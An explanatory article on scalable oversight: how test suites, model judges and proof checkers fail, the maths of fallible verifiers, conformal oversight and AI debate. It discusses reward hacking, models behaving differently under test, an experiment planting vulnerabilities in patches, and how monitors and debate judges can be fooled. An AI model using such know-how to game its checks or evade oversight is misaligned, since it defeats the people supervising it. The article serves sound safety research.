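# Scalable oversight and reliable verifiers for increasingly capable language models

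## What a verifier is and why oversight depends on it

Language models are computer programs that produce text, including software, mathematical proofs and instructions to other machines. Companies now give them a lot of skilled work, and someone or something has to decide whether that work is right. Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise systems whose work the overseer could not reliably evaluate unaided. Most of its proposals are better ways to check that work. Much of the disagreement in the field is about how these checks fail and to what extent more computing power can fix them.

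The generator is the model that produces the answer, program, proof or action. The verifier is the person, test suite, proof checker or other model that accepts, rejects or scores that output. A judge is a verifier that decides by reading and reasoning, as a person or a language model does. Ground truth is whether the output is actually correct, and the verifier's verdict may not match it.

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The verifier is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. The programmer tests 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. Tests can also fail a correct function, for instance if it returns "yes" when the expected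 answer is "true".

Suppose the model writes 100 such functions, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and the tests accept 57 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The true-accept rate, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, is 95%. The false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, is 25%. Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 57 of 67, or 85%. Precision depends on the model as well as the tests. If a weaker model got only 20 of 100 functions right and both accept rates stayed the same, the tests would accept 19 correct functions and 20 wrong ones, for a precision of 49%.

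A sound verifier never accepts an output that is wrong relative to a stated specification. *W13 Review*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, notes that "you can only verify what you have specified." The slides also show a fragment of code that runs only when a scrambled version of the input equals 10. Ordinary tests will almost never reach that branch, so they are unlikely to reveal what it does.

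### Relying on a verdict and training on it

The programmer who ships the function because the tests pass is using the verifier for certification, to justify relying on an output. People also certify whole models this way, from their results on many tasks. An AI company that rewards a model whenever the tests pass is using the same verifier for reinforcement. A false accept in certification lets through one faulty function, but in reinforcement it affects what the model learns. The 10 wrong functions earn the same reward as the 57 right ones, so the model learns the divisible-by-four shortcut along with the real rule. It might even learn to write functions that recognise the three test years and return stored answers. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well with the verifier without doing the intended task, and training experiments have produced many examples of it.

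In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and train the generator to score highly with it. RLHF therefore uses two verifiers in sequence, a person and a model trained to imitate the person's judgments, and the generator can score highly by exploiting the mistakes of either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed reward models as a general route to systems that act as their users intend. It assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

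Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a mechanical check, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem, a test suite for a program, or a proof checker for a formal proof. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) equates the ability to check solutions with the ability to build an environment for reinforcement learning. The check is consistent and uses few resources, and nobody needs to read the output. Human judgement enters earlier, when someone writes the tests, and any requirement they forget goes unchecked for the whole training run.

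Both methods use training compute, the computation used to change the model. Inference compute is what a finished model uses while it works, for example to reason at greater length or to write fifty leap-year functions instead of one. More samples raise coverage, the probability that at least one of them is correct, but a verifier still has to identify a correct one, and tests on 2023, 2024 and 2028 cannot distinguish it from a function that ignores the century rule. Developers can also use inference compute for verification, by having five models read the function. If all five overlook the century rule, they will agree on the wrong answer. An error that several verifiers all miss is a shared blind spot, and adding more verifiers that have the same blind spot does not expose it.

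### How the term changed its meaning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight as one of five research problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. The robot's designers might want to maximise how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. The robot should throw out candy wrappers but set aside a stray phone. Asking people what they have lost would settle doubtful cases, but the robot can ask only occasionally.

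The remedy that Amodei and colleagues discussed at most length was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally and must learn which easily observed signals predict it, and when. They hoped that a rare but reliable check would discourage the agent from hiding a mess, since doing so breaks the link between the user's first impression and the true reward. Their discussion assumes throughout that a person can tell whether an office is really clean by taking the time to check.

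By 2022 the cost of human supervision was no longer the main worry. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge such a system's work. They expected any solution to involve "extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models", and they tried out an experimental design in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do, and the result is graded by experts or against an answer key.

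Recent papers tend to treat the first meaning as if it were the second. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both credit the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems more capable than their evaluators. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names both problems, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. The breadth of the term has drawn complaints. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists what it calls dubious arguments for and against the field, including the charge that scalable oversight just means getting superhuman AI to do what people want, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary late-stage capabilities work.

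### Why more comes to rest on the verifier

The case for worrying about verifiers as models improve has four steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Training favours what the verifier accepts. Where accepted and correct come apart, the reward follows acceptance. Experiments that train models against imperfect verifiers show how far the two drift apart.

2. Stronger models take on work that their overseers cannot redo. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not grow with AI progress. He expected RLHF to start failing where the two curves cross, and proposed using AI to help the human evaluators. Audits and incidents from systems in use show how much unreviewable work models already do.

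3. The errors that remain are harder to see. Developers find and remove the errors that the verifier catches, so the survivors are disproportionately ones it misses. Surface quality stops being a clue as well. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* (February 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao observes that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, and that AI "has broken that signal". Measurements of verifier error on the outputs of successively stronger models test this step.

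4. More therefore rests on the verifier, and on the model's own truthfulness about what it did. The relevant experiments vary the capability gap, the difference in ability between overseer and overseen, or try to get models to report what they know. One of the former, by Kenton and colleagues in 2024, found by the account in *The Oversight Game* that weaker models can supervise stronger ones in some regimes but not once the gap becomes too large.

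When a better model's remaining errors are harder to catch, the answers a reviewer accepts can still become more reliable. Suppose a reviewer catches every careless mistake and no subtle one. If a model gives 60 right answers out of 100, with 30 careless mistakes and 10 subtle ones, the reviewer accepts 70 answers, 10 of them wrong. A better model gives 88 right answers, with 2 careless mistakes and the same 10 subtle ones. The reviewer's false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, rises from 25% to 83%, but precision also rises, from 86% to 90%, so people who rely on the accepted answers are slightly better off. However, the reviewer now catches only 2 of the 12 errors and has little power left to correct the model. That loss matters more if the subtle errors are also the more harmful ones, or if the reviewer's verdicts are used in training.

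Truthfulness, in the fourth step, means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes, which may be false. A model that misreads a log and reports that all tests passed is honest but wrong. A model that has stored the answers to the three test years but reports a general solution is dishonest, if it represents the difference at all. Training for honesty cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. When the model has the knowledge, the problem is elicitation, which means getting the model to use or report it. Bowman and colleagues make this distinction by calling a model capable if modest tuning or a few examples make it perform well, and misaligned if it is capable in that sense but performs badly when simply asked.

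### Work past routine checking in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He released roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel can check every logical step. Alpöge says that a printed version would be far too long for a human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later, the Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. They had run several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann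 Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They also confirmed that the code stated the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments the model generated, which is tolerable because a near-sound verifier has checked them.

OpenAI also released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. On October 6, a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't invalidate the solution, but readers had assumed that the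 checker verified the paper when it had verified only the code.

Software has no such checker for most of what people want from it, and the older problem of scarce attention has returned there. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of changed code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for the others. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, and the share of changes without detected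 AI use that got a human review stayed near 80%, though reviewers commented less per line. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Verifier's law and the objection to it

Wei generalized from mathematics and code to a "verifier's law," which states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He considers a task easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years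 to verify. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Someone who adds 1900 and 2000 to the tests for a leap-year function works out those cases once, and every later check is quick and much better at catching errors.

As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also says that a benchmark that did not meet his first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because researchers had already selected for tasks that are easy to check. The law may still hold, but we can learn little from benchmarks about tasks that were never made into benchmarks.

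John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, disputes the underlying intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He argues that people who hold this intuition are often thinking of problems in NP, roughly the class whose solutions are easy to verify, so their examples don't show that verification is easier in general. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

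Commenters on the post objected that an overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. It can send a program back if it is unclear whether it halts, or demand a proof. Another commenter thought semiprimes, numbers with exactly two prime factors, were a better example. Multiplying two primes is quick, while recognising the product as a semiprime means factoring it. But a generator that hands over the two primes makes that check easy. These replies all assume that the generator cooperates. One contributor argued that verification becomes hard when there is an adversary, possibly an implicit one, because the verifier then has to work on every input. Sending back unclear work offers little protection against an adversary searching for work that looks clear but is wrong.

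The optimists in that thread answered that it is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole but usually easy to confirm one that someone points out, so one AI could look for flaws and people could check its findings. A sceptic replied that fixing flaws until the AI reports no more does not prove that none are left. The sceptic seems right that this process cannot certify software as secure, at least without independent evidence of how many flaws the AI misses. The optimists' scheme could still be very useful for catching some errors and discouraging others.

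Reinforcement learning puts adversarial pressure on a verifier even when no person or model intends to deceive. A colleague who gets leap years wrong does so by accident, and a few tests have a fair chance of catching the mistake. Training generates a huge number of outputs and reinforces those that pass, including those that pass only because the tests miss an error. A test suite that is good enough for reviewing a colleague's code may therefore be a poor reward for training a model.

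## What theory says about fallible verifiers

Suppose a developer has a model that is often wrong and a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. The developer can draw many samples and submit one that the verifier accepts. The exact chance that the submitted answer is correct follows from probability theory, and with enough samples it depends only on the model's solve rate and the verifier's error rates.

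### The precision ceiling

Let the solve rate p be the probability that a single sample is correct, and let t and f be the verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and the verifier accepts a sample of either kind with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

The developer draws N samples and submits a random one of those that pass, or nothing if none does. This amounts to taking the first sample that passes, since the order of the samples carries no information. At least one sample passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and a sample that passes is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

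success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, along with a version for several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability of success approaches a/s, the verifier's precision on the task.

If a task has p = 0.30 and the verifier has t = 0.90 and f = 0.10, then a = 0.27 and s = 0.34, so the ceiling is 79%. The table compares success with coverage for this task and for a harder one with p = 0.02 and the same verifier.

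| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.30 | Success, p = 0.30 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Success, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79% | 87% | 16% |

On the easier task, ten samples almost always include a correct answer, but the developer fails to submit one 22% of the time. Drawing ninety more samples lowers that failure rate by about one percentage point.

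The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) × t/f, so this verifier improves the model's odds ninefold, however many samples the developer draws. On the harder task, the model starts at odds of 1 to 49, and the verifier raises them to only 9 to 49, which means an accepted answer has a 16% chance of being correct. Reaching 99% would require a false-accept rate of about 1.9 in 10,000, compared with 39 in 10,000 on the easier task. The verifier therefore has to be best on hard tasks, where people most want to spend extra samples.

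Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model cannot match it, however many answers it samples. For example, a strong model that gets 85% right on the first try beats unlimited resampling from a weak model whose accepted answers are right less than 85% of the time.

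A sound verifier is the exception because f = 0, so s = a, the ceiling is 100%, and success is 1 − (1 − tp)^N. False rejections only increase the number of samples needed. On the harder task, a sound verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers needs about 250 samples for 99% success, and one that accepts half of them needs about 460. Resampling could still fail if the verifier rejected every correct solution, as Stroebl and colleagues note. Soundness also guarantees only that an accepted answer meets the stated specification, as in the Navier–Stokes case.

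Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, which makes resampling less accurate than the verifier's overall precision suggests. Suppose p = 0.30 for half the tasks and p = 0.02 for the other half. With one sample per task, 63% of accepted answers are correct, because most of them come from the easy half. If the developer resamples every task until a sample passes, only 47% of submissions are correct, because the hard tasks now supply half of the submissions and most of those are wrong.

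Suppose that a correct submission earns one point and a wrong one loses one point. The best policy for this workload is to stop after four samples, and allowing sixteen or more gives a lower expected score than submitting nothing. If every task had the same solve rate, each accepted sample would have the same expected value, so the developer should sample either without limit or not at all. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of samples on programming problems was often below ten, even when computation was free.

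### Scores, thresholds and training

Many verifiers return a score, and a developer can raise the threshold for acceptance until false accepts become rare. This takes more compute, because the share of samples accepted, s, falls as the threshold rises, and an acceptance takes 1/s samples on average. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the benefit of the extra compute using the ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate t against the false-accept rate f as the threshold varies.

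If some correct answers score above every wrong one, a high enough threshold gives 100% accuracy. Otherwise, t and f both shrink to zero as the threshold rises, and accuracy levels off at a value that depends on the limit of t/f, which is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. A slope of 9 with p = 0.30 gives the same 79% as before. Submitting the highest-scoring of N samples leads to the same limit as N grows.

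Results on a small budget are very little help in predicting this limit. On the harder task above, three samples give 4.8% success with the fallible verifier and 5.3% with a sound one that has the same true-accept rate. With a hundred samples, the success rates are 16% and 84%. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy observed up to any budget is compatible with accuracy later going to zero or to 100%. Even if the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, early results can't show whether a verifier has stopped helping or will eventually give perfect accuracy. To find out, a developer has to measure false accepts directly among the top-scoring answers, where data may be scarce.

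The ceiling also applies to reinforcement learning, at least in an idealised case. Developers often train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the distribution produced by resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. In the example, the trained model would give only answers that pass, and 79% of them would be correct. The verifier could not improve the model further, because every answer would already earn full reward.

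The share of correct answers could fall below 79%. The vanishing penalty keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions, but a model that gave only wrong answers that pass would earn the same reward. Experiments are needed to measure how far real training drifts in that direction.

### Asking the verifier again

Another use for extra compute is to ask for several verdicts on each answer and follow the majority. If the verdicts were independent, three calls would turn accept rates of 90% and 10% into 97.2% and 2.8%, and raise the ceiling at p = 0.30 from 79% to 94%. Nine calls would raise the ceiling to 99.8%.

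A judge that wrongly accepts an answer once will tend to accept it again, and so will other judges. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability q of acceptance, with calls to the judge independent once q is fixed. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly every answer with q above one half and rejects nearly every answer with q below it. If every q is 0 or 1, all calls on a given answer agree, so extra calls don't change the result.

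Write T_k and F_k for the true-accept and false-accept rates of a majority of k calls, with k odd. Putting them into the ceiling formula gives an exact condition. For a fixed task and unlimited samples, k calls give a lower ceiling than one call if and only if

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

A majority vote does harm when it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. An increase in false accepts does not by itself make the vote harmful.

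Iyengar gives one example where majority voting lowers the ceiling and one where it raises it, both with p = 0.40. In both, 60% of wrong answers each pass a call with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05, so one call accepts 47% of wrong answers and a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. In the first example, 90% of correct answers always pass and 10% never do, so voting leaves the true-accept rate at 90% and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, every correct answer passes a call with probability 0.6, so voting raises the true-accept rate from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the extra false accepts. With real language-model judges, Iyengar found that extra calls helped on one set of questions but not on another.

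The majority rule causes the harm in the first example. With the same verdicts, requiring all nine to be approvals would still accept 90% of correct answers but only about 4.5% of wrong ones, for a ceiling of 93%. A stricter rule can't filter out wrong answers that pass every time. If 5% of wrong answers always pass, any rule that accepts unanimously approved answers will accept them, however many calls are made. At p = 0.30, the ceiling is then at most 90%, even if the rule accepts every correct answer.

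All of these formulas assume that samples for a given task are independent, with fixed probabilities of being correct and of passing, though these probabilities can differ between tasks. Iyengar warns that the formula does not model duplicated or near-duplicated answers, which could bias its predictions, especially when N is large. The problem is bigger if the model is shown which attempts failed and revises them, because its later attempts then depend on the verdicts, and f can rise during the search as the model's answers shift toward whatever passes. The ceiling computed from ordinary samples would then be too high.

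### Certifying a whole model

People also use verifiers to estimate how often a model will fail in future. Suppose a tester runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^n, which drops below 5% once r exceeds roughly 3/n (because ln 20 ≈ 3). The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

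The trials have to be independent and drawn from the same kinds of cases the model will later face. Thirty scenarios reworded ten times each may provide little more evidence than thirty trials, which can only show that the failure rate is below about 10%. The bound doesn't hold at all if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A clean record then shows only how the model behaves under test, and more trials of the same kind only measure that behaviour more precisely.

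Clean verdicts are weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the verifier misses failures. A verifier with false-accept rate f catches a share 1 − f of failures, so n clean verdicts bound the failure rate at about 3/(n(1 − f)). If the verifier catches one failure in five, 300 clean verdicts give a bound of 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect verifier. The tester needs outside evidence for the catch rate, because a verifier that catches nothing would return the same 300 clean verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language-model judges of transaction agents in production, concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate without independent human data.

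If the judge does report failures, and the tester knows its accept rates, a correction is available. Rearranging s = tp + f(1 − p) gives

p = (s − f)/(t − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for imperfect tests in general. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, estimates t and f from a calibration set of outputs with known labels, and adds confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the usual large-sample theory requires the calibration set to be independent of the test set, and t to differ from f. If t and f are equal, the verdicts carry no information about correctness. If they are close, the correction becomes unstable and the intervals can widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

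In the running example, the judge accepts 34% of outputs, and the correction recovers (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 30%. A tester who believed f was 5% would estimate 34%, and one who believed it was 15% would estimate 25%. In general, a small error δ in f moves the estimate by about δ(1 − p)/(t − f) in the opposite direction. In this example, that is nearly one percentage point for every point of error.

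For a very reliable model, errors in the true-accept rate t matter more than errors in f. If p = 0.99, the same judge accepts 89.2% of outputs. Doubling the assumed f to 20% barely changes the estimated failure rate, from 1.0% to 1.1%. But if the tester takes t to be 91% instead of 90%, the estimate rises to 2.2%, and at 89% it falls below zero. Nearly all of the rejections are false alarms, so the tester has to know the false-alarm rate, 1 − t, very precisely to estimate the real failure rate.

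A judge's accept rates measured on one model can be reused for the next only if they are the same for both models, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. Suppose the new model has a true success rate of 40%, but its wrong answers are more plausible and pass 20% of the time. The old correction would give an estimate of 47.5%. Iyengar finds that false-accept rates on fixed programming tests tend to rise with the capability of the generator, so this error would tend to overstate the success rates of stronger models. Accept rates can also vary among one model's outputs. The estimation method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has an extension that allows for this.

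Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether a model meets a reliability standard. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) constructs a test that keeps the risk of certifying an unreliable model below a chosen level, such as 5%, even with an imperfect judge. With a worse judge, certifying the same model takes a larger sample. A model that clears the standard by a wide margin is also easier to certify than one that barely meets it.

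### How many labels a model judge can save

Calibration sets need ground truth, and expert labels are expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) suggests that even a large number of cheap model verdicts can't replace most of those labels when the judge is no better at the task than the model it judges, which is the case that matters most in oversight.

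They first show why a judge's raw verdicts are not enough. In the notation used here, the judge overstates a model's score by f(1 − p) − (1 − t)p, so the bias depends on the model and, for yes-or-no questions, can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades models by comparing their answers with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions where the judge is wrong. The judge marks each of those additional correct answers as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

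A judge that usually agrees with the truth can still rank models incorrectly. If it agrees 85% of the time, it can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models whose true scores are more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most.

A method called prediction-powered inference can remove the bias caused by the judge's errors. The tester averages the judge's verdicts over a large sample, then adds the average difference between truth and verdict on a small labelled sample. With optimal weighting and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the estimate is as precise as one from 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no unbiased method does better, and that the factor is at most two when the judge is no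 more accurate than the model it evaluates.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions incorrectly, and a judge of those answers gives at least 10 wrong verdicts. If the judge catches all ten of the model's errors, it must also raise at least ten false alarms. If it catches six, it misses four and must raise at least six false alarms. In every case, at most half of its objections are valid. In the best case, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels (ρ²) is 0.44, so a thousand labels plus unlimited verdicts are as informative as about 1,800 labels alone. In experiments, savings beyond a factor of two appeared only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

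The theorem is about estimating a model's average score. A judge whose objections are right half the time could still be very useful for finding individual errors, since a person can check each objection. The factor-of-two limit no longer applies to a judge that becomes more accurate than the model, perhaps with help from tools or other models.

### Guarantees that adjust during use

The bounds above assume that future cases resemble past trials. Conformal decision theory avoids this assumption by adjusting a system while it runs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the theory to a setting where several weaker overseers score an agent's actions.

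At each step the agent proposes several actions, each with a utility U. One of them is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Each action's penalty Δ is the sum of how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the baseline. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ sets the level of caution. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the action did harm, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target loss rate and η is a step size. This makes the agent more cautious after harm and slightly less cautious after each harmless step.

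Adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by η times the number of steps. There is also some level λ̄ above which the system always picks the baseline and incurs no loss, so λ can't rise more than one step past it. It follows that after n steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value. If (λ̄ − λ₀)/η is 9, the average after a thousand steps exceeds the target by at most one percentage point.

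This bound holds for any sequence of cases, including one an adversary chooses. It doesn't rely on a test phase, so it holds even if the agent behaves differently in testing and in use. It assumes that the baseline is always harmless, that the overseers' scores separate every other action from the baseline at least slightly, and that someone observes the true loss after every step.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy in scalable oversight because it requires ground truth about each action, though only after the fact. Random errors in the observed loss average out, and a bounded delay adds a term that vanishes with time, but systematic errors remain. If the loss comes from a judge that catches one harmful action in five, holding the reported rate to 5% allows a true rate of 25%.

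The experiment on software patches had unusually good ground truth because the researchers planted the harm themselves. Across 300 real software issues, they secretly told a coding agent to insert a vulnerability into its most thorough patch about half the time, and ten calls to a weaker model scored each patch. When the target rate for accepting vulnerable patches was 5%, the system accepted them on 5.0% of issues, and when it was 20%, on 17.0%. At the 5% target it solved 14.3% of the issues. Always choosing the minimal patch, the baseline, would have solved 12.0%, and choosing the most thorough patch without restriction would have solved 29.0%. The system therefore kept to the target but recovered only a small part of the usefulness lost by always choosing the minimal patch.

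A bound on the average still allows harmful actions to occur close together. With α = 0.05 and the numbers above, λ falls a little at each step while the agent does nothing harmful. If the agent turns harmful after a thousand such steps, it could take about sixty harmful actions in a row before the system falls back on the baseline, and the guarantee would still hold. The patch experiment kept λ from dropping below zero, which would cut the run to about ten if λ also started at zero. Even ten may be far too many if one of them is irreversible, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes the method as poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

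## Proofs that a weak judge can check a stronger system

A verifier can check a claim much better by questioning the generator than by only reading its finished answer. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and someone else claims that the colours differ. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while a bluffer has to guess and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

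In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a prover, which may be far more powerful and entirely untrustworthy, and then accepts or rejects its claim. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, with certainty or high probability. Soundness means that no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim, except with small probability.

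These two properties resemble the true-accept and false-accept rates, but soundness covers every possible strategy, including any that training might find.

### Debate with unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using two models as provers. Both answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

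One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are seven, and the other, the challenger, disputes it.

1. The claimant has to divide its total between the two halves of the range. It says there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15. The challenger picks the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13.
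2. The claimant says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The challenger picks 12 to 15.
3. The claimant says that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15. The challenger picks 14 and 15.
4. The claimant says that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and the challenger wins.

A false total can't be the sum of two true ones, so the challenger can always pick a half whose total is false. If the claimant had said six and answered truthfully throughout, the challenger would have lost whichever halves it picked. The judge only has to add two totals each round and test one number at the end. Each round halves the range, so a claim about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, more than 10^30 of them, takes 100 rounds.

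The method extends to a very large class of questions. Let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be the judge's verdict on a question q after the statements x₀, x₁ and so on. The claimant can force a win if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

Irving and colleagues conclude that, with optimal play, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE using a judge whose running time, like the length of the debate, grows only polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A judge who checks one model's answer with no opponent can handle only problems in NP.

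Optimal play is a big assumption because it requires both debaters to have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. In the prime-counting example, the challenger must know how many primes each half contains. The fastest method the paper cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers with n binary digits, or roughly 10^15 steps when n is 100. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and base the practical case for debate on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

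The second debater matters because the work that people want to oversee includes human judgments, such as whether a paragraph is misleading. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single unlimited prover is enough for all of PSPACE, but his proof turns the computation into polynomials and evaluates them at points that correspond to no real input. A person can judge either of two paragraphs but not a point partway between them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that theorems such as Shamir's are false for computations that consult a black box, such as a human judge. Competition between two provers avoids this limitation.

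The judge also needs to look at very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the number of places the judge must inspect in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters with limited computing power can't always tell which half of a false argument is wrong. Suppose the claimant says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The claimant splits its argument into two subclaims, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. To know which subclaim is false, the challenger has to locate a factor, and no publicly known method can do that for such a number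 in a reasonable time.

The challenger can only guess, and after a wrong guess the remaining subclaim is true and the claimant wins. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand halvings, so the challenger has practically no chance of guessing right every time. The claimant doesn't know the factors either, and it wins without doing any hard computation.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem had emerged in debate experiments without anyone designing it. A judge could settle the case above with the fast test, but there is no such test for a research plan or a large program. The judge sees only that the challenger can't find a flaw in the argument. If the judge gave the challenger the win anyway, the challenger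 could defeat any correct argument by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere.

### Writing out every step

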